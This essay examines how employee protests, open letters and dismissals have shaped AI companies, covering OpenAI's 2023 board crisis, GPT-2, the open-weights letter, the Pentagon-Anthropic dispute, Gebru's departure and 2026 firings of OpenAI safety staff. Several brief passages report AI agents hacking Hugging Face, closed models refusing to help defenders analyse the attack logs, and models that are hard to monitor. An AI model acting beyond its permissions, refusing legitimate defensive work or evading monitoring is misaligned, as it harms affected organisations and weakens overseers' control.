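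That would not be enough for a slowdown, which requires companies to exchange information about their research or show it to an outsider. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can hold safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Regulators could issue guidance faster than Congress could pass an exemption, but guidance would not stop customers from suing.

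## Does peer pressure always favour caution, and whom does it represent?

Most of the protesters so far wanted a company or a government to be more careful. But the employee protest that won the biggest concession at any AI company restored a chief executive whom the board had dismissed partly for resisting its oversight. Researchers have also attacked a company for holding back a model, and in 2026 more than 200 companies campaigned against restrictions on releasing models openly.

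### OpenAI, November 2023

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board could legally dismiss the chief executive. Tasha McCauley testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that when she joined the board in 2018, she believed this structure would help the company resist pressure from investors (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

On 17 November 2023, McCauley and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman. One of them, Helen Toner, later testified that the reason was "a pattern of behavior" related to his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, according to Fortune (2026). Another, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

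The directors weren't trying to stop a particular model, and a law firm's review later concluded that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. But their distrust of Altman still mattered for safety, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't believe what the chief executive tells it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes how Altman told the board in 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and how Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

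Over the weekend the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but practical obstacles soon ended the talks. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned.

On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 650 people had signed by 11:45 a.m. and more than 737 by 6:58 p.m. (McKay, *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*). By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, which removed much of the usual risk of resigning.

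OpenAI's board reinstated Altman within five days of dismissing him, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman still runs the company three years later.

The staff's threat to leave almost certainly helped bring Altman back. Sutskever signed the letter himself, and testified that he had feared the company would otherwise be destroyed. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return. Neither group could dismiss the directors of a nonprofit, but the staff could leave them in charge of an almost empty company. The staff also had their executives, investors and Microsoft on their side, whereas the Google employees who opposed Project Maven had to overcome their own management.

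### Why nearly everyone signed

Some of the staff may have been more loyal to their colleagues than to Altman. Loyalty to him is the simplest explanation for the letter, and McKay thought it showed how much goodwill he had earned. But Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way", and one employee conceded that Altman was "not the best CEO", according to a Business Insider report quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. The unity didn't last long either, and by May 2024 OpenAI was in turmoil again (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*).

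The signatories gave a different reason in their letter, saying that the board had provided no evidence for its allegations. They said they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees" (PYMNTS). Their complaint was fair, since the board still had not clearly explained the dismissal three days later, according to Fortune (2023). Even Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive the directors had just appointed, promised to investigate how they had handled the dismissal.

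Toner said on a podcast that the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out (Gizmodo (2024)). This explains their silence before the dismissal much better than their silence afterwards. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had taken much of his memo from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and had not checked her account with several of the other people it described.

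Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and Fortune called it "as good as dead" without Altman. The employee who doubted that Altman was the best chief executive added that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake".

The share sale explains why staff wanted Altman back, but not why they would have gone to Microsoft, where they would have lost their stakes in OpenAI. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". The directors could not tell how many people were bluffing, and they might have lost the company if they had tested the threat.

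Money can't explain every signature, though. Some of the 747 had probably joined too recently to own many shares. Sutskever said he was not worried about losing his equity, which is believable because he had put it at risk by voting to dismiss Altman.

Finally, some people may have signed out of fear. Toner said employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid of what he might do to them. McCauley testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Some employees later told Business Insider they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech.

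Toner and McCauley lost this dispute, so they have a motive to doubt that the staff freely chose the other side. But some employees plausibly did sign out of fear. By Monday night only 23 people had not signed, and anyone who expected Altman to return had good reason to sign. In Granovetter's model, people join a protest once enough others have joined to make it worthwhile. Here, each new signature also made it riskier not to sign. The last hundred signatures are therefore much weaker evidence of what employees believed than the first hundred.

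The share sale and distrust of the board are the best-supported explanations for why employees signed, and many people probably had both in mind. OpenAI could learn more by comparing how quickly employees with large and small stakes signed. If people with nothing to sell signed just as early, the money mattered less than Toner thinks.

### Did the staff make OpenAI less careful?

That depends on what would have happened if the board had held out. If most employees had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have built similar models there, outside the control of OpenAI's nonprofit board. Someone who cared only about safety could therefore have signed the letter. If most were bluffing, the board would have kept a functioning company and found a chief executive it trusted.

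When the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought this was not such a case. A board willing to accept the company's destruction can't be forced to back down by a threat to destroy it, but these directors were evidently not willing to accept that outcome.

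Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. At the end of 2024 the company told her it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. Nobody can show that the old board would have saved the team, but the crisis weakened the board's main power, because every later director knew that OpenAI's staff might leave if the board dismissed Altman.

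The jury sided with Altman over Musk in the case where Campbell and McCauley testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But it was deciding Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable mission, not whether the board had been right in 2023.

### GPT-2 and the case against holding back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). It published only a much smaller version at first, because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news and spam. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and complained that outsiders could not check its results or study the model's faults.

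The criticism of OpenAI for initially withholding the full GPT-2 model was a reputational sanction against caution. The critics had a reasonable case, since people could already write fake news cheaply and GPT-2's text often drifted off topic. OpenAI answered that some later model might be too dangerous to publish, and that researchers would handle it better if they had already practised considering the risks before release.

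OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The criticism may have sped up the full release, but so may the model of the same size that two recent Brown University graduates published in August. Once their model was public, withholding OpenAI's prevented very little.

Others pressed for caution instead. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that summer that he had built a copy of GPT-2 and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere who worried about the precedent. To prevent any copy from being published, they would have had to persuade everyone able to build one.

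The critics did not turn openness into a lasting norm at OpenAI either. In 2020 the company offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers. By then it wanted to sell access to its models, which probably influenced the decision more than other researchers' opinions did.

### The open-weights letter, 2026

The dispute over openness returned in July 2026, when the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download and run on their own computers. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, published a letter on 24 July urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. More than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

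The letter concedes that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it also argues that openness can be safer, because outsiders can look for flaws in an open model, people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and relying on a few closed models creates a small number of points of failure.

When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that month, closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models instead (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). This supports part of the argument, because it shows that defenders can need an open model, but it doesn't show that every model is safe to release.

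Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argues that nobody can revoke or update an open model after release. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company published its own position three days after the letter, warning of cyberattacks and biological attacks but saying it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The letter may have prompted Anthropic to say this, but there is no sign that it changed the company's view.

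Axios observes that how a company makes money can help predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model people run. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would face more competition. But Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models, and both signed within days. They gave up little by doing so, because the letter did not commit anyone to release a model.

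The signatories were organisations, so a signature such as Google's does not show whether most of its researchers agreed or were even asked. "Pacing the Frontier", which individual employees signed, came out four days later, and OpenAI endorsed that too. The two texts are compatible, since a government can build tools for slowing AI development without restricting open models now. But they moved the debate in different directions, and people on both sides said they were making AI safer.

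### Who elected the researchers?

Defence officials raised this objection most forcefully during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the limits on its model Claude. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations. He told reporters it was "not democratic" for a company to add its own policies on top (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026)). He wanted safeguards, but thought they should suit military work, where people may react too slowly, for example, to shoot down a swarm of drones attacking a base.

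Michael was criticising a company, but his argument applies at least as well to its staff. Top researchers can earn hundreds of millions of dollars, and Curi reports that any deal between their companies and the Trump administration will also have to satisfy the researchers. Policymakers complained to her that the companies opposed some regulatory proposals and then supported others. Views within the administration differed, however, and a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner.

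A few thousand people who mostly live in the same places and share a profession are a poor sample of the public. They may be wrong about what an army needs, and voters can't remove them. Managers can similarly object that they answer to a board and to the law, while the organiser of a petition answers to nobody if it damages the company.

This objection applies whether or not peer pressure favours caution, and especially to OpenAI's staff in 2023, who defeated the board that the company's rules had made responsible for its mission. Anyone who defends the Google engineers who opposed drone targeting but condemns the OpenAI employees, or the reverse, needs a reason other than preferring one cause.

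### What the researchers can reply

One reply appeals to freedom of conscience. A democratic government can decide to buy a weapon, but that does not normally oblige a particular engineer to build it. Amodei said he could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms, and Norbert Wiener declined to help a missile researcher in 1947 on similar grounds.

Michael answered that a company can't sell AI to the military and then stop the military from using it for military work. But Anthropic's limits were already in its contract, according to Fortune (2026), and the Pentagon wanted to remove them. Michael's answer would be strong if Anthropic had hidden the limits until the Pentagon depended on Claude, but a customer who knows the limits beforehand can buy from somebody else.

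Conscience applies only to a person's own actions, so researchers who want to influence the decision itself need to appeal to something else, such as their knowledge of how these systems fail. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons on these grounds. Officials may decide how much risk to accept, but they will decide badly if they misjudge how often the system makes mistakes.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, had faced Google's protesters himself and had no obvious reason to side with technology workers. Yet he also criticised the Pentagon's approach, writing of its attack on Anthropic that "everyone loses in the end" (Fortune (2026)).

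Expertise helps less with Amodei's other limit, on domestic mass surveillance. Engineers can explain what surveillance AI makes possible, but they have no special authority on whether the government should be allowed to conduct it.

The researchers can also argue that the democratic checks Michael relied on are weaker than he suggested. He cited a "robust set of laws" on surveillance, but those laws allow the purchases of personal records that worried Amodei. For autonomous weapons, he pointed to Pentagon regulations, which the Pentagon can generally rewrite without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers from both parties had also raised concerns about how the Pentagon was treating Anthropic, so its demands did not simply reflect the will of elected representatives.

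Still, a gap in the law does not entitle AI researchers in particular to fill it, though it is a good reason for them to ask Congress to act, and perhaps to refuse the work until Congress does.

### When refusing becomes blocking

Refusing to do a job is different from preventing anyone from doing it, but enough refusals can have the same effect. Suppose a government project needs 20 engineers, and 100 people in the country have the skills. If 60 refuse, the government can still hire 20 of the other 40. If 85 refuse, only 15 are left, which is too few. Each of the 85 has made the same personal choice as each of the 60, but together they have blocked the project for everyone.

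The Pentagon had given four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, so it still had other suppliers after Anthropic's refusal. In the short term, though, the refusal came closer to a veto. Michael said he was shocked to discover how much the department relied on Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). He also said that after the American raid that captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the military had used Anthropic's AI. An official could reasonably worry about what such a supplier would do during an operation. Anthropic replied that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that the company had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner" (The Republic).

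"We Will Not Be Divided" called on Google and OpenAI to hold to the same limits as Anthropic. This would have made the refusal much more effective, because the Pentagon would have had fewer other companies to turn to. It would also have made the refusal harder to defend as a matter of conscience alone, since the aim was to leave the government without an alternative.

The OpenAI employees were in a similar position. Each had the right to resign, and the directors remained legally free to let them go. But 747 employees threatened to leave together in order to make the board's decision unworkable. To justify that, they needed to be right that the board had made a mistake, not just about where they wanted to work, and most of them had not seen the board's evidence.

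Employees who want to stop a kind of work everywhere can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for a law, because elected officials can then say no. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did something close to this.

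## When does pressure rebound on the people who apply it?

Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had their chief executives' approval and risked little. Other employees have lost their jobs after challenging their managers, in what looked to colleagues like retaliation. A dismissal can also discourage others from speaking up. Peer pressure can harm its targets too, when researchers condemn someone who did nothing wrong or punish a small mistake severely.

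Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so most disputes about it are over whether the company's stated reason for a dismissal was the real one.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru was best known for *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini. It found that commercial face-analysis programs got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men.

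That autumn Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* reviewed the risks of making language models ever larger. Training them used a lot of energy, and there was too much training text for anyone to check, so the models picked up racist and sexist material. Their output was also so fluent that readers might think the models understood it. Google already used a language model in its search engine.

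The authors got internal approval and submitted the paper to a conference. In November a Google vice-president told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of all Google employees. Gebru replied that she would take her name off if Google explained how it had reviewed the paper and who had objected, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the review and telling colleagues that writing more documents about diversity achieved nothing.

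On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, because parts of that email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru said Google had fired her, but Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned after the company refused her conditions. He also said the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of two weeks and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

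Google's complaint about the email was reasonable, since few employers would like a manager telling staff to stop working on a company programme. But Gebru had offered to leave on a date to be agreed, and Google chose the date itself, citing the email as its reason. So even on Google's account, it ended her employment early because of how she had complained. Her case also shows that threatening to resign is risky because the employer may accept.

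At first, people still spoke out after the dismissal. A petition supporting Gebru collected 4,302 signatures from outside Google and 2,695 from Google employees, about two-thirds as many as signed the letter against Project Maven. A week later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised that some employees had questioned their place at the company because of her departure, but he did not offer her the job back.

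In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account. She had reportedly used a script to search her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

Mitchell's case illustrates a problem for anyone who wants to prove mistreatment by an employer. They need documents to be believed, but collecting documents can break the company's security rules. The employer can then fire them for a real violation, even if it would have ignored the same violation by someone else.

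### What the protest over Gebru changed

Several people gave something up to support Timnit Gebru. David Baker, an engineering director who had been at Google for 16 years, resigned. Luke Stark, an AI ethics researcher at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 research award from the company. Two roboticists withdrew from a Google workshop. FAccT, the conference that had accepted the disputed paper, suspended Google's sponsorship.

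Samy Bengio, who managed hundreds of researchers and had defended Gebru in public, resigned that April. He didn't mention her in his farewell message. Google had recently moved her former team out of his division, so he may have left partly because he had lost responsibilities.

On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google announced changes following an internal investigation whose findings it did not publish. It would judge senior executives partly on diversity goals, assign more staff to retaining employees, handle sensitive departures differently and simplify its approval of research papers. The protest almost certainly caused these concessions. But they did not give researchers what Gebru had wanted, which was to know who had rejected a paper and why, and to be able to argue with them.

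The Ethical AI team survived under a new head, Marian Croak, who said in May 2021 that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. The field therefore gained researchers at Google even though the team had lost both its leaders. The headcount doesn't show whether the new staff were as free to criticise Google's products as earlier staff had been.

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra review that year for papers on "sensitive topics", such as the analysis of faces or the classification of people by race or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. Managers promised a clearer process by the middle of 2021. But in 2023, according to The Washington Post, Dean told researchers that Google would share its AI discoveries only after turning them into products. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that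 DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Competition with OpenAI explains these later limits better than the dispute with Gebru, but researchers clearly did not win a lasting right to publish.

Google's attempt to keep its name off "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" failed. The paper came out in March 2021, with Margaret Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and the publicity brought it far more readers than a literature review normally gets. That December, Timnit Gebru founded her own research institute with $3.7 million from charitable foundations, support that a junior engineer who lost a job in the same way could not expect.

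### Three dismissals at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. It also gave information to Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR published a detailed report in late August. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and released data on only one week of the agents' operation, according to The New York Times.

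Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its own investigation of the hack. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Mikita Balesni was trying to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can follow what the models are doing. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

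OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. In a four-page letter published on 8 October, they denied this and also denied leaking a story to The Information about a technique that could make OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. They wrote that the dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and warned that the company might use them to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

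Each of them also gave an individual account:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the reason she got was that she had opened an executive's email. She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it had not done. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive "within minutes", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).
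- Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests as a corporation, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and a spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also praised the three for their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

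Later in the month, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

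### Were the OpenAI dismissals retaliation?

OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a frontier model is built, and police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. An employee who evades the limits on an audit, even with good motives, has also made a decision that belongs to the company.

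But the two sides may disagree about what was confidential. The letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, kept his managers informed and had the support of executives and board members. It also says OpenAI was writing its policies on the incident "in real time". Korbak or Balesni could have sincerely thought that talking to an auditor was part of the job, while a security team reading the rules later could have considered it a leak.

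The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because a careful person discussing an AI security incident would use them too. They also make it harder for the researchers to prove their innocence, since they can't produce the conversations.

The timing is weak evidence of retaliation. Bot Mutiny notes that all three had posted in September either in favour of pacing the frontier or about safety concerns. But OpenAI had endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" that summer, and it would be odd to fire three people for a view the company officially shared. Korbak's claim is more worrying because it concerns his dealings with an auditor, which could have embarrassed OpenAI in a way that a general call for caution would not.

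If Wang's account is complete, the reason was surprisingly minor for a dismissal. But OpenAI said it had found a number of violations among the three, so the account may leave something out.

OpenAI could resolve much of this without revealing secrets. It could name the rules the researchers broke, and say whether it checked other employees' phones and how it treated those who did the same things. If a product engineer had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher and kept his job, the stated reason would look like a pretext. OpenAI did not tell TechCrunch which policies were involved, and no outside body has publicly reviewed the evidence.

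OpenAI had already had a similar dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its superalignment team. He wrote a memo warning that spies could steal the company's models and research secrets. After a major security incident, he gave the memo to the board and, by his own account, received an official warning for doing so (Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said it had not fired him over his security concerns.

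### How a justified dismissal can still silence people

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, its refusal to explain why could discourage staff from having legitimate conversations with outsiders. To use invented figures, suppose its safety staff have 100 conversations a year with outside evaluators, and five of them break a rule. If OpenAI dismisses someone and says exactly which rule they broke, it may prevent those five. If staff don't know what the rule was, they may avoid 50 conversations, including 45 that the company should want them to have.

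The outside evaluators would then learn less about the models. This matters because employees often know about a problem first. According to a letter from 20 House Democrats that Constantin describes, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

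A chilling effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people didn't say. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) that there was already a chilling effect on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. He was a critic of the company, and a fall in publications could also have other causes, such as staff leaving. Better evidence would be the number of concerns employees raised through internal channels before and after October 2026, or the number of outside evaluators who reported that their contacts had stopped replying.

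Some employees evidently were not frightened into silence, since the letter responded to accounts of the dismissals circulating among OpenAI staff. The dispute also brought new scrutiny from the House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, who wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to maintain OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight. They wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups.

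OpenAI said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It had already promised, before the dismissals, to admit such assessors, so the idea didn't come from the letter, but the letter may have made the promise harder to drop.

### The PULSE dispute

Critics can harm people too. In June 2020, researchers at Duke University had just released PULSE, a program that turns a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one. Many faces look identical once blurred, so PULSE can't recover the original. It searches the faces that another AI model can generate and returns one that would match the picture if blurred. Somebody gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man's face.

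Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that this happened because the training photographs were mostly of white people. If researchers trained the same system on photographs from Senegal, he said, everyone would look African. Gebru replied that she was tired of this framing, and that biased data was not the only cause of machine learning's harms.

LeCun was right that the data mattered, but the program's design matters too. Suppose that 80% of the training faces that fit a blurry picture are white. A program that chooses among them at random will return a white face 80% of the time, while one that always chooses the most common kind will return a white face every time, even though the data is the same. The artist Mario Klingemann used the same face generator to produce a much better likeness of Obama, which suggested that PULSE's search was part of the problem.

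Gebru's objection was broader. She and others had argued for years that harm also depends on who builds a system, what they use it for and whom they consult. LeCun answered with a long series of posts, which many people thought condescending towards a Black researcher who was an expert on the subject. After about a week, he announced that he was leaving Twitter and asked everyone to stop attacking one another, especially Gebru.

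LeCun kept his job and his reputation as a scientist, and he later returned to Twitter. Gebru received abuse as well. In response to the original criticism, the Duke researchers added a discussion of bias to their paper, a useful result that did not depend on anyone attacking LeCun.

Still, the episode shows how a punishment can become excessive without anyone intending it. If 2,000 people each post one mild rebuke, each person may have acted reasonably, but the recipient gets 2,000 rebukes. Nobody decides on the total or can stop the rebukes when there have been enough. A famous scientist can withstand such criticism far more easily than a doctoral student who makes the same remark.

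### Punishment without a hearing

In December 2020 a group of researchers wrote an open letter to *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, condemning boycotts of individuals, attempts to get people fired and online mobs. They thought these tactics threatened free scientific debate.

Their concern is partly about due process. A court or disciplinary committee has to state the accusation, hear the accused, weigh the evidence and choose a proportionate penalty, and it usually allows an appeal. An online campaign offers none of this, and its participants may not have checked the facts. For example, critics demanded that Springer withdraw its offer to publish the criminality paper, but Springer said it had never made one.

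But formal procedures can be unfair too. Gebru faced objections from people Google would not name, and she had no way to appeal. Critics often go public because they don't trust the institution that would hear their complaint. It would also be absurd to require a hearing before anyone can say that a colleague's argument is wrong.

A campaign to have someone dismissed needs much better evidence than criticism of a claim, because the employer may act to end the embarrassment without investigating. When the dispute was about training data, LeCun could answer the argument and readers could judge both sides. Researchers can reduce the risk of a mistake by asking for an explanation first, as Toby Walsh did when he wrote to KAIST a month before announcing the boycott.

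### What whistleblower law protects

Signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter argued that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them were still legal. Two laws have since closed part of that gap, and a bill in the US Congress would go further.

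| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law on AI, security vulnerabilities, and substantial and specific dangers to the public |
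| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | The employer or public authorities, and the public in some circumstances | Federal authorities, Congress or managers |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on the company's response.

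Under its most useful provision, an employee who sues only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A company that had overlooked the same conduct by other employees would find this difficult.

The European protection has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers far more people and lets them go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But most frontier researchers work in California, where a European rule is unlikely to protect them from being fired. Google DeepMind's staff in London are also outside the EU, though British law has long protected workers who report dangers to health and safety.

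SB 53 would not have protected Gebru, because bias and energy use are not catastrophic risks under its definition. Korbak's work probably made him one of the employees it covers, and it would protect him if he warned his manager about a catastrophic risk. But METR is not on the list of permitted recipients. If OpenAI dismissed him for telling METR something he should not have, SB 53 would probably not protect him, even if the information was true and important. The federal bill, as introduced in May 2025, has the same gap.

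SB 53 also does not protect contractors, employees who leak to journalists, or people who object to work that is lawful and not catastrophically dangerous, such as those Google dismissed after the Nimbus protests. American labour law may give these objectors some protection if they act together over their own working conditions, but it is doubtful whether objecting to the customer counts.

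## What separates the campaigns that worked from those that did not?

These disputes differ in so many ways that comparing any two can support almost any theory of why protest succeeds. Several researchers have instead compared many disputes at once, some studying workers harmed by AI and others studying engineers with ethical objections or companies facing consumer boycotts. None studied exactly the kind of pressure that AI researchers use, but together their findings narrow down the likely explanations.

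### When employers fix harm to workers

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *No Simple Fix*, began with 577 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm from AI. They kept the 71 incidents, from 2008 to 2023, in which AI had harmed a worker and the worker's own employer, or a platform the worker relied on for income, was responsible. For each one they recorded:

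- whether the harm fell within the worker's professional expertise
- whether the worker had labour-market power, meaning a profession that is hard to enter or pays more than average
- whether workers responded, and if so whether they protested together, went to the press, complained internally or took legal action
- whether the employer fixed the harm by correcting the system, abandoning it or paying compensation

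They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which groups cases by their combination of conditions and calculates how often each combination goes with an outcome. It removes conditions that make no difference, leaving the simplest combinations linked to that outcome.

The paper gives the overall share of harms that employers fixed as 26%, but this looks like a misprint. One combination with six fixes accounts for 18.2% of all fixes, so there must have been 33, or 46% of the 71 incidents. These are some of the combinations linked to a fix:

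| What the AI did | Workers and their response | Harms fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Managed workers | Labour-market power, any response | 6 of 7 |
| Managed workers | Expertise and labour-market power, internal complaint | 3 of 3 |
| Managed workers | No relevant expertise, legal action | 7 of 9 |
| Managed workers | No relevant expertise, collective protest | 2 of 3 |
| Recommended or removed content on a platform | Neither kind of power, any response | 3 of 4 |
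| Did a person's work | Expertise and labour-market power, no response | 5 of 7 |
| Did a person's work | Neither kind of power, no response | 3 of 5 |

An algorithm at Stanford's hospital gave medical residents only 7 of 5,000 Covid vaccine doses, although many of them treated Covid patients. The residents wrote an open letter to management. Schoolteachers in Houston sued over software that their district used to evaluate them.

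Nedzhvetskaya and Tan conclude that workers with expertise or labour-market power are more likely to get a harm fixed, and that others have to rely on the law. That is plausible, but there are very few cases. In the last two rows, one more fix among the weaker workers would have put them ahead of the stronger ones. The perfect record of internal complaints is also suspect, because a company has little reason to publicise a complaint it ignored. Workers whose internal complaint fails also often try another tactic, and the study then records them under the later one.

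Few of these workers had built the AI, and they were objecting to how it affected them. Stanford could vaccinate its medical residents sooner without losing a customer, whereas the Google employees who opposed Project Maven wanted the company to give up the Pentagon's business. Those employees also had no obvious legal claim over how the Pentagon used its drones.

The platform cases may be more relevant. In three of the four, the system had clearly misapplied the company's own content policy, so managers had a reason of their own to correct the mistake. Critics of Google's missing model card had a similar advantage in 2025, since Google had promised to publish one.

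### What objectors say and what they do

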